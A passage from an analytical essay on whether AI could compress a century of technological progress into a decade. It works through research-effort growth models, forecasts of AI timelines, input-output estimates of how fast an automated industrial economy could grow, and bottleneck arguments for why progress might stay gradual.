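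The least certain step in the 25-fold estimate is the one from more efficient training to more efficient running. One rule of thumb in the footnotes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* implies that a tenfold gain in effective training compute only reduces the compute needed to run a model to about a third. AI research effort would then grow about eightfold a year. The 25-fold estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the option of running cleverer AI researchers instead of more of them, as well as improvements that developers make after training, such as teaching a model to use tools.

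"Hundreds of times faster" also makes the gap sound larger than it is. The paper's ratio of 600 comes from dividing the annual growth of AI effort, 2,400 per cent (a 25-fold increase), by the 4 per cent growth of human effort. Human effort doubles in about 18 years and AI effort in under three months, so the gap measured by doubling time is about 80-fold, which is still enormous.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios for the decade after parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing because developers can't get enough power for larger ones, and other trends are about 30 per cent slower than in 2025. In the aggressive scenario, parity comes early and AI also speeds up the improvement of AI.

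| Growth per year | Early 2025 | Conservative decade after parity | Aggressive decade after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute for running AI | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | At least 25-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Rise in AI research effort over ten years | | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

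At one point the paper's text gives ten billion for the conservative scenario, but the components multiply to ten million.

### From research effort to progress

Ten million times the effort would not make progress ten million times faster. Economists who study growth often describe the relationship with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, usually measured by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. L is research effort, δ is a constant, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of technology, δ L^λ / A^β.

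The exponent λ (lambda) represents the parallelism penalty, which arises partly because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort brings only ten times the speed. The exponent β (beta) represents the rising difficulty of ideas. If β is 0, a constant research effort keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. If β is 2, each time technology doubles, the same effort produces only a quarter of the previous growth rate.

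The best-known evidence that β is well above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measures US research effort as spending on research, software and other intellectual products divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Effort on this measure has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has declined somewhat, so the growth produced by each unit of effort has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

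Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline in most of the narrower fields they examined. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. In corn breeding, research productivity halved every 7 or 11 years, depending on which research the economists counted.

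β varies far more than these declines do, because it measures the fall in research productivity relative to the progress made in the meantime. Chips improved so quickly that β for Moore's law is only 0.2, against 3.4 for the whole economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. Without a parallelism penalty, doubling the density of chips raises the research effort needed to maintain the same growth rate by about 15 per cent, while doubling the productivity of the whole economy raises it more than tenfold.

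Some measures don't show ideas getting harder to find. Cotton research became more productive on one of its two measures, and cancer research saved more years of life per publication in the mid-1980s than in 1975, though the trend later reversed. The figure for the whole economy is also rough, because it leaves out foreign research and because productivity can grow for reasons other than new ideas.

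Estimating λ is even harder. Effort and technology have mostly risen together, so it is hard to tell from the data whether progress came to require more effort because researchers got in one another's way or because the remaining ideas were harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and his co-authors in assuming that λ is 0.75, which lowers a later estimate of β from 3.1 to 2.4. They suspect that the penalty for adding researchers would be smaller for AI. They cite a 2024 work by the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent penalty to a decline in researchers' average ability, since the most able people become researchers first. Extra copies of an AI system would be as able as the first, but they might tend to have the same ideas, which would increase duplication.

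### A worked example

Suppose that without AI, research effort would grow by 5 per cent a year for a century while technology advanced at a steady rate. Effort would end up about 131 times as high as it began, and the whole increase would go into offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Making the same advances in a decade means overcoming the same difficulty, so researchers would still need that 131-fold increase.

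To go ten times faster at each level of technology, they also need 10 times the effort if λ is 1, 100 times if λ is 0.5, and about 2,150 times if λ is 0.3. Multiplying these figures by 131 gives the effort they would need by the end of the decade, as a multiple of the level just before it began.

| λ | Effort for tenfold speed at a fixed level of technology | Effort needed by the end of the decade | Years of ordinary progress in a decade if effort rises 10 million-fold |
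|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | About 1,300 times | About 260 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | About 13,000 times | About 190 |
| 0.3 | About 2,150 times | About 280,000 times | About 107 |

The last column shows the equation's solution for the conservative scenario, in which effort rises at a steady rate throughout the decade. Even with a severe parallelism penalty, the result is slightly more than a century of progress. β has no column because it affects the ordinary century as much as the compressed one. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, the century that AI has to match also contains less progress.

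MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and assume that effort grows by 4 per cent a year. In their ordinary century, productivity grows by 1.25 per cent a year, which raises A about 3.5-fold. They find that a century of progress in a decade requires effort to rise about 620-fold, through an immediate jump of 21.5 times followed by ten years of growth at 40 per cent. This is too low, because ten years at 40 per cent multiplies effort by only 29, while a century at 4 per cent multiplies it by 50. Correcting this gives about 1,090, close to the 1,000 they use in their summary. They also report that the conservative scenario would deliver more than 300 years of progress, but an exact solution gives about 280. Neither correction changes the conclusion, because the conservative scenario supplies thousands of times more effort than a century of progress in a decade requires.

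### Whether AI has to improve itself

Good's intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI to speed up the next, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario does not. They think there is roughly an even chance that AI systems working on their own algorithms would make progress accelerate, and they claim that a century of progress in a decade is likely either way. Their argument is harder to dismiss than Good's, because someone who expects self-improvement to stall still has to explain why AI research effort would stop growing.

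The scenario assumes that for a decade after training runs stop growing, algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year and the compute for running AI doubles every year. Developers have never had to improve algorithms while training runs stayed the same size. The benefits of many new algorithms appear only in large training runs, so progress might slow once the runs stop growing.

It is easy to overstate how much AI progress could slow without undermining the argument. Total research effort has to slightly more than double every year to produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that effort would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress became a hundred times slower, but a hundredth of 2,400 per cent is 24 per cent a year. If total effort grew at that rate, their equation would give about 19 years of progress in a decade.

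### Experiments and equipment

The equation counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, materials and time to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs would make the speed-up smaller than their simple model predicts. They allow for this by raising the required effort tenfold, from 1,000 times to 10,000 times.

They give several reasons for thinking this is enough. If experiments were scarce and research labour was plentiful, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of it to designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, use simulations where these are accurate enough, and direct people to run more experiments at the same time. A single AI researcher could have expert knowledge of many fields and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

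Their other reply is that the overall pace of technology is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made none. This supports their warning that institutions may soon face a century's worth of new problems at once. It is less convincing as an argument about technological maturity, which requires capabilities close to the maximum in nearly every field. A civilisation with superb software but no way to slow ageing would still be technologically immature.

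The allowance of ten is a guess, and a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much depends on it. The footnote credits the economist Phil Trammell with the point. Suppose AI researchers begin with the tasks that many of them can do at once. As their numbers grow, a growing share of the remaining work consists of experiments that must wait for earlier results. Progress might then rise with the logarithm of effort. If λ starts at 0.75 and the level of technology is held fixed, a ten-million-fold rise in effort speeds up progress nearly 180,000-fold under the usual equation, but only 13-fold under the logarithmic one. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that, once they also account for progress getting harder as technology advances, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

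The historical data can't show which curve is right. Bloom and his co-authors studied a 23-fold rise in effort, and the two curves look fairly similar over that range. Applying either curve to a ten-million-fold rise is a very long extrapolation.

### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an earlier essay by Dario Amodei, made a similar forecast for biology, where experiments are often slow. Amodei, a former biology researcher, heads the AI company Anthropic. He describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

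Amodei's argument rests on how biologists make their most useful discoveries. He estimates that about one major tool or technique a year accounts for more than half of progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast.

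The CRISPR example is good evidence that some discoveries are delayed because no one has had the idea yet. It is weaker evidence of how common such discoveries are, since a list of famous successes leaves out the good ideas that failed because the necessary instrument did not exist or a trial in patients went badly.

Amodei himself acknowledges limits on how much AI could speed up progress. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few collider results to choose between theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Legal rules, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow progress further, and the laws of physics can't be broken. He expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits in time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments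 on animals.

These limits are why he forecasts a tenfold acceleration and not a hundredfold one. He is very sceptical that biologists could make a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Oddly, he is more open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because there would be time for a few rounds of experiments and a great many projects could run in parallel.

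Amodei argues that clinical trials, an apparent obstacle to rapid progress, are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. When a drug has a large effect, a trial needs fewer patients to detect it, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. Trials of anti-ageing drugs are the exception, and for these he too hopes for reliable chemical markers.

If Amodei is right, the compressed century would bring some but not all of the changes on Bostrom's 2009 list. He expects lifespans to double to about 150 years, well short of the 500 on the list. But he also expects most mental illness to be curable, along with everyday troubles such as anxiety and anger. If psychological suffering became rare as a result, that by itself would meet one of Bostrom's conditions. Whole brain emulation, which Amodei considers almost certainly possible in principle, would probably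 take longer than ten years even with powerful AI.

### When AI might match human researchers

Both forecasts count from when AI can do a researcher's work, so their dates depend on when that happens. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match human researchers within two decades and could do so well within one.

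The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes more specific forecasts about AI research itself, using two milestones inside AI companies. The first is an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The second is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which arrives when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

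AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and described a serious weakness in their original method. That method extrapolated from the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

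The largest change came in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

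This is a large revision to base on an estimate for one company, and METR thought the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. On the later figure, the scenario was about a third too fast, which is still much closer to events than a forecast of little change.

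Even if the group is right about 2027, parity might come later. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research, whereas parity, as MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term, covers research in every field.

The date of parity would also affect how fast AI research effort grows afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop that growth, probably by 2035. If parity comes in the next few years, developers will still have room to train larger systems, and AI research effort could grow at roughly the rate in the aggressive scenario. If parity comes in the 2040s, training runs will probably have stopped growing, and the conservative scenario gives the better estimate.

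## The case that self-expanding automated industry sets the pace

AI could speed up physical production as well as research. If AI systems could run robots well enough to replace human workers in mining, manufacturing and construction, machines could build more machines without the human workforce having to grow. Physical output would then double far faster than it does today, in what is known as an industrial explosion. On this view, progress towards technological maturity is limited by how fast machines can build the laboratories, chip factories and power stations it requires.

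Such growth does not depend on science, because a second factory can be a copy of the first. Better algorithms, by contrast, require new ideas, which tend to get harder to find. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software.

### Three stages

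*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described "rough research note", divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch what they do and advise them in real time, while other systems redesign the production line and coordinate large projects. None of this requires better robots, so it could start as soon as AI is good enough at thinking.

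Davidson and Hadshar guess that this stage would raise physical output about tenfold, once. They multiply three gains:

- a doubling from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm;
- a tripling from running every organisation as well as the top firms;
- another doubling as people whose office jobs have gone to AI take up manual work.

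The tripling looks too high, since firms also differ in productivity because of their equipment, location and prices, which advice cannot quickly change. The physicist Damon Binder, whose own calculation comes below, assumes AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between manufacturing plants. The last doubling is doubtful too, because extra workers add little without extra machines to use.

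In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Different machines in many factories would make parts for one another, so the whole collection could reproduce even if no single robot could copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, it could double in about a year, though they conclude "a few years" in their appendix. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

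The third stage is manufacturing at molecular scale, where very small machines could work much faster than large ones.

### How fast an economy of machines could copy itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) provides the best evidence for a first doubling time of about a year. Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI and robots can replace every worker but that nobody invents anything else. He then uses official statistics to work out how fast such an economy could grow.

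His main source is an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. The column for carmaking, for example, lists how many cents' worth of steel, electricity and glass go into a dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The most recent detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

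To see how figures like these determine a growth rate, suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine factories, and its machines need no human workers. A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a factory builds two new machines a year, using 5 tonnes of steel for each, so one steelmaking machine can supply one factory machine. New machines start work the following year, and a tenth of the existing ones wear out each year.

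With 100 machines, the best plan is to put 50 in each industry. The steelworks make 500 tonnes of steel, the factories turn it into 100 new machines, and 10 old machines wear out, leaving 190. The table shows what happens if one thing changes.

| Case | Machines after one year, from 100 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best split: 50 make steel, 50 build machines | 190 | 13 months |
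| Poor split: 80 make steel, 20 build machines | 130 | 32 months |
| Machine-builders work twice as fast, with the best split for that speed | 223 | 10 months |
| People take half of the new machines for their own use | 140 | 25 months |

The growth rate depends on every step in the production loop. Making the builders twice as fast less than doubles the growth rate, because two-thirds of the machines then have to make steel.

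Von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines, also found how to calculate the best rate for any number of industries. As *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains, the task is to find the largest multiple by which the output of every good can exceed the amount of it that went in. In the first row of the example, the multiple is 1.9 a year. For Binder's version, let x be the list of every industry's output. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

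x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with every industry producing something, and its growth rate is the fastest the economy can sustain.

Binder gives the technical details in a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses 398 of the industries, because the other categories don't match between the rows and columns of the tables. He adds two more, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

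| Assumption | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment, and other energy sources replace fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Buildings take an average of six months to become useful, and equipment one month | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
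| People consume as much as a standard economic model of saving predicts | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The economy of 2017 grew far more slowly than this because people consumed about four-fifths of what it produced, and most of the rest replaced worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also have been pointless without more people to staff them. An automated economy could put nearly all its output into expansion, and would produce a different mix of goods. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5.

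The result is not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. The doubling times range from about 1 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable.

The pace of growth depends on what robots and computing cost. Binder writes in the article that a tenfold rise in their cost would not significantly affect growth, but in his technical series the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. His source's plausible range for the compute needed to match a human brain spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold error is quite possible.

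The pace of growth also depends on how much people consume. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This appears to leave out construction delays, since it is about twice the ten-month figure he gets without them. Including the delays and higher mining and energy costs would make it about 28 months. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that rival powers could put unlimited amounts into an arms race, but the first doubted that this was a normal extension of today's economy. Very high reinvestment seems more likely under intense competition between countries or companies than in an economy that mainly serves consumers.

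### Starting from today's economy

The doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy is more like the second row of the two-industry example, with too much of some things and too few machines that make machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to reach the right mix if AI could replace every worker tomorrow and people kept consuming as much as they do now.

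US output of machinery and metals could double within months because it is so small compared with what rapid growth would require. Output of electricity and other utilities would grow most slowly, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. Binder uses utilities as a proxy for the whole economy. Their output would double in about four years and again in about two more, after which growth would approach its maximum rate. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

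The best strategy is much the same whatever people want to produce. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the "turnpike theorems", which show that the best path to almost any distant goal stays close to the path of fastest growth for most of the way. Similarly, a driver on a long journey will detour to reach a motorway and leave it only near the end. People who wanted more houses in ten years would therefore start by building machine tools and steelworks.

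A planner could follow such a path exactly, but real investors would have to discover it while competing for the same scarce machine tools. The model also assumes robots can do every job from the first day. Binder acknowledges that this may make his transition too quick, but notes that industry may already have moved partway towards the right mix by the time such AI exists.

### Doublings in days or weeks

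Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate after the first doublings, because manufacturers usually find ways to cut costs as they make more of something. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same effort would produce twice as many, and their growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from records of other industries that the cost would halve after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

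Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the figure they give for the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The total time stays under six years, however many doublings there are. Since nothing can double infinitely often in six years, some limit has to stop the acceleration, and the important question is how soon.

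Davidson and Hadshar consider energy as the limit on the number of robots. With 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, people could run about 100 trillion humanoid robots that use as little power as a human body, a billion times the roughly 100,000 that manufacturers had built by 2025. By the time there were that many, their number would be doubling every few days, every few hours or in less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall. The last figure is absurd, which suggests that the method is a poor guide so far beyond the data.

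Living things give a more realistic idea of what is possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days, so a biological machine with a simple brain can reproduce that fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same comparison but adds that industry, unlike fruit flies, has to respect property rights and get planning permission. Industry also has to make computer chips.

A shorter doubling time also requires faster construction. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why with a one-industry model whose growth rate g satisfies

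g = k e^(−gT)

Here k is the growth rate if new equipment could start work immediately, and T is the delay before it does. If k is 2 per year, output doubles in about four months without a delay and in about seven months with a six-month delay. If the equipment were ten times as productive, output would double in 13 days without a delay, but would still take about ten weeks with the six-month delay. Cheaper robots would therefore make output double within days only if builders could also finish factories that quickly.

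Binder thinks existing methods could allow doublings every four to eight months. An automated economy would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and it could use cheap equipment that wears out quickly. It could also bring back older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. He calculates that an energy system using technology that does not exist yet could reproduce itself in weeks, but he warns that robots and chips may take longer because their supply chains are much more complex. Industrial data therefore give some support to doublings in months, but doublings in days or weeks are speculative.

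### Whether AI could run the robots

All these figures depend on AI being able to do physical work. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote work includes engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. He also points out that people have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The machines were capable enough for this work, but each one needed a skilled operator.

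This is a good argument that the main obstacle is control rather than hardware. It is also nearly true by definition, because operating a machine from another room is a remote job, and an AI system that could not do it could not do *all* remote work. But AI that can replace programmers and mathematicians may arrive years before AI that can thread a cable through a wall. Davidson and Hadshar expect such a gap, partly because office work leaves behind documents and screen recordings that AI can learn from, while recordings of physical work are scarce and expensive to collect.

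General-purpose robots are still at an early stage. According to the International Federation of Robotics, about 4.7 million industrial robots were working in factories at the end of 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of them repeat a narrow set of movements. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. Binder reports that by August 2026 robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that language models could direct robot arms and fly drones. Maintaining a steelworks is much harder, partly because an occasional mistake there could be dangerous.

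Price is less of a problem. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000, although full-sized models have cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks, or in about 36 weeks if it worked at a third of a person's speed and spent half its time under repair. Manufacturers could probably expand quickly as well. Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Nobody has yet built a robot with the necessary skills, but once someone did, it would therefore spread quickly.

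### Average costs at a much larger scale

An input-output table records what an average dollar of output required in 2017. The next dollar may require more, especially once output has doubled several times, because miners use the best deposits first. Today's copper ore, for example, is about 0.5 per cent copper. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore of about 0.15 per cent, which would require roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

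Even so, metals are unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed twice as much equipment, Binder's estimated growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.70 a year. If it needed ten times as much, the rate would fall to 0.32, mostly because of oil and gas. Larger factories may also be more efficient than average ones, which would lower costs.

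A more serious concern, raised by another reader of Binder's series, is that makers of the most advanced chips might be unable to expand fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long waits by building more capacity at once, though he had not studied the problem in detail. His reply is not convincing, because an input can be a small share of total cost even if its producers cannot double their output in a year. If every robot needs a chip, a shortage of chips would hold back the whole loop, however little they cost.

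The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected more broadly that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because a maximum growth rate shows what the equipment would allow, while actual growth would also depend on investors, governments and how soon capable robots arrive.

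### More output and new capabilities

An industrial explosion without scientific progress would produce a huge but technologically immature civilisation. An economy that doubled ten times using 2017 methods would make about a thousand times as many cars and as much steel. If its power use grew at the same rate, it would pass Type I on the Kardashev scale after nine doublings, assuming it could find the energy and get rid of the heat. But it would still have no way to stop ageing, emulate a brain or place molecules one by one.

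Self-expanding automated industry would shorten the wait for equipment. Davidson and Hadshar point out that some kinds of research may not speed up until industry can build the necessary experimental facilities. Rapid growth could provide thousands of laboratories, new particle colliders and prototype factories, along with more chips and power for AI researchers. Binder also expects technology to keep advancing. He thinks AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and would transform production again.

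At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 235 years to rise a thousandfold. On Binder's figures, automated industry would do it in about 16 years if factories ran day and night and nearly everything were reinvested. The first two doublings would take about six years and the next eight about ten. The expansion would probably take longer than this, because people would consume part of the output and some industries would lag behind. But even at three times that length, the physical expansion would take less than half a century.

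Some research would still be slow, because a thousand laboratories cannot finish a three-year mouse study any sooner than one can.

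## The case that progress will stay gradual or level off

Sceptics about rapid progress think that slow steps, such as a three-year mouse study, will limit the speed of research and economic growth, and that organisations will take decades to put AI's capabilities to use. A few suspect that technology will stop advancing long before it gets close to the feasible maximum Bostrom describes.

### What one slow step does to the whole

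Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and 10 of them go on a step that nobody can speed up. If AI does the other 90 weeks of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 weeks. If it does them a hundred times as fast, the project takes about 11. Even if AI did those 90 weeks of work instantly, the project would still take 10 weeks.

More generally, if a share s of the time is stuck and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole project goes

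1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast, which can never be more than 1/s. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about the benefits of adding processors to a computer.

| Share of time that is stuck | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
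| 20 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5 per cent | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A century of progress in a decade means going ten times as fast, so at most a tenth of the time can be stuck.

This limits how soon a project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. A thousand teams working in parallel would have a thousand results after the same ten weeks. The limit matters most when each project depends on the result of the previous one, as when chemists have to see how one drug does in patients before they design the next. The share of work that can't be sped up can also shrink, because researchers who keep waiting for the same step have good reason to look for a way around it.

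### Weak links

Economists have a similar argument about whole economies. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat production as a large number of essential tasks, some of which machines do and some of which people do. A standard way to combine the tasks is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is a "weak link", and unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce only a limited total. For example, with two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. If there are 100 units of each task, output is 50. Increasing the first task ten-thousandfold, to a million units, raises output to just under 100, which is slightly less than double.

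In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how activities that are hard to improve come to dominate the economy, because goods that become easy to make also become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in US data that uneven innovation has slowed overall productivity growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computing. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

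Aghion and his co-authors apply the same formula to research. If machines do a fixed share of research tasks and people do the rest, the number of human researchers eventually limits the flow of new ideas. Growth can be permanently faster if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. But Aghion and his co-authors find that if σ is below 1, growth explodes only if machines can do every task.

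Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to work out the timing. They estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950, then project the economy forward using a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. The table shows two versions, one based on the whole private business sector and one based on the computer industry.

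| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 | Over 6 per cent by 2030, nearly 10 per cent by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after 75 years or more | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

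Once income becomes infinite, the equations no longer describe a real economy. The fast version also starts with an unrealistic growth rate of 4.2 per cent a year, when the actual rate is about 2 per cent. In the slow version, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's essay, reaches a similar conclusion for the medium term.

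The historical estimates behind the model are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They call the work preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

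### Where the freed workers go

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did an unlimited amount of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by only 18 per cent (19 on an exact calculation). Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent, even with σ at 0.5.

These figures assume that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing. If they instead moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the workforce in those jobs would double. By the same formula, GDP would rise by about 48 per cent with the existing buildings and machines, and by about 138 per cent once those had doubled too.

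Binder makes a similar reply to the bottleneck argument. If one task in 20 still needed people, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the same 1/s limit that sceptics regard as a ceiling, with s at one-twentieth, but Binder emphasises how much growth it allows.

The weak-link formula allows even more growth than Binder claims. Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy, with equal effort on each, and machines then become able to do unlimited amounts of 95 per cent of them. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output when σ is 0.3, but it assumes that the number of people on the remaining tasks stays the same. If everyone moves to those tasks, each task gets 20 times as many workers, and output rises about 72-fold.

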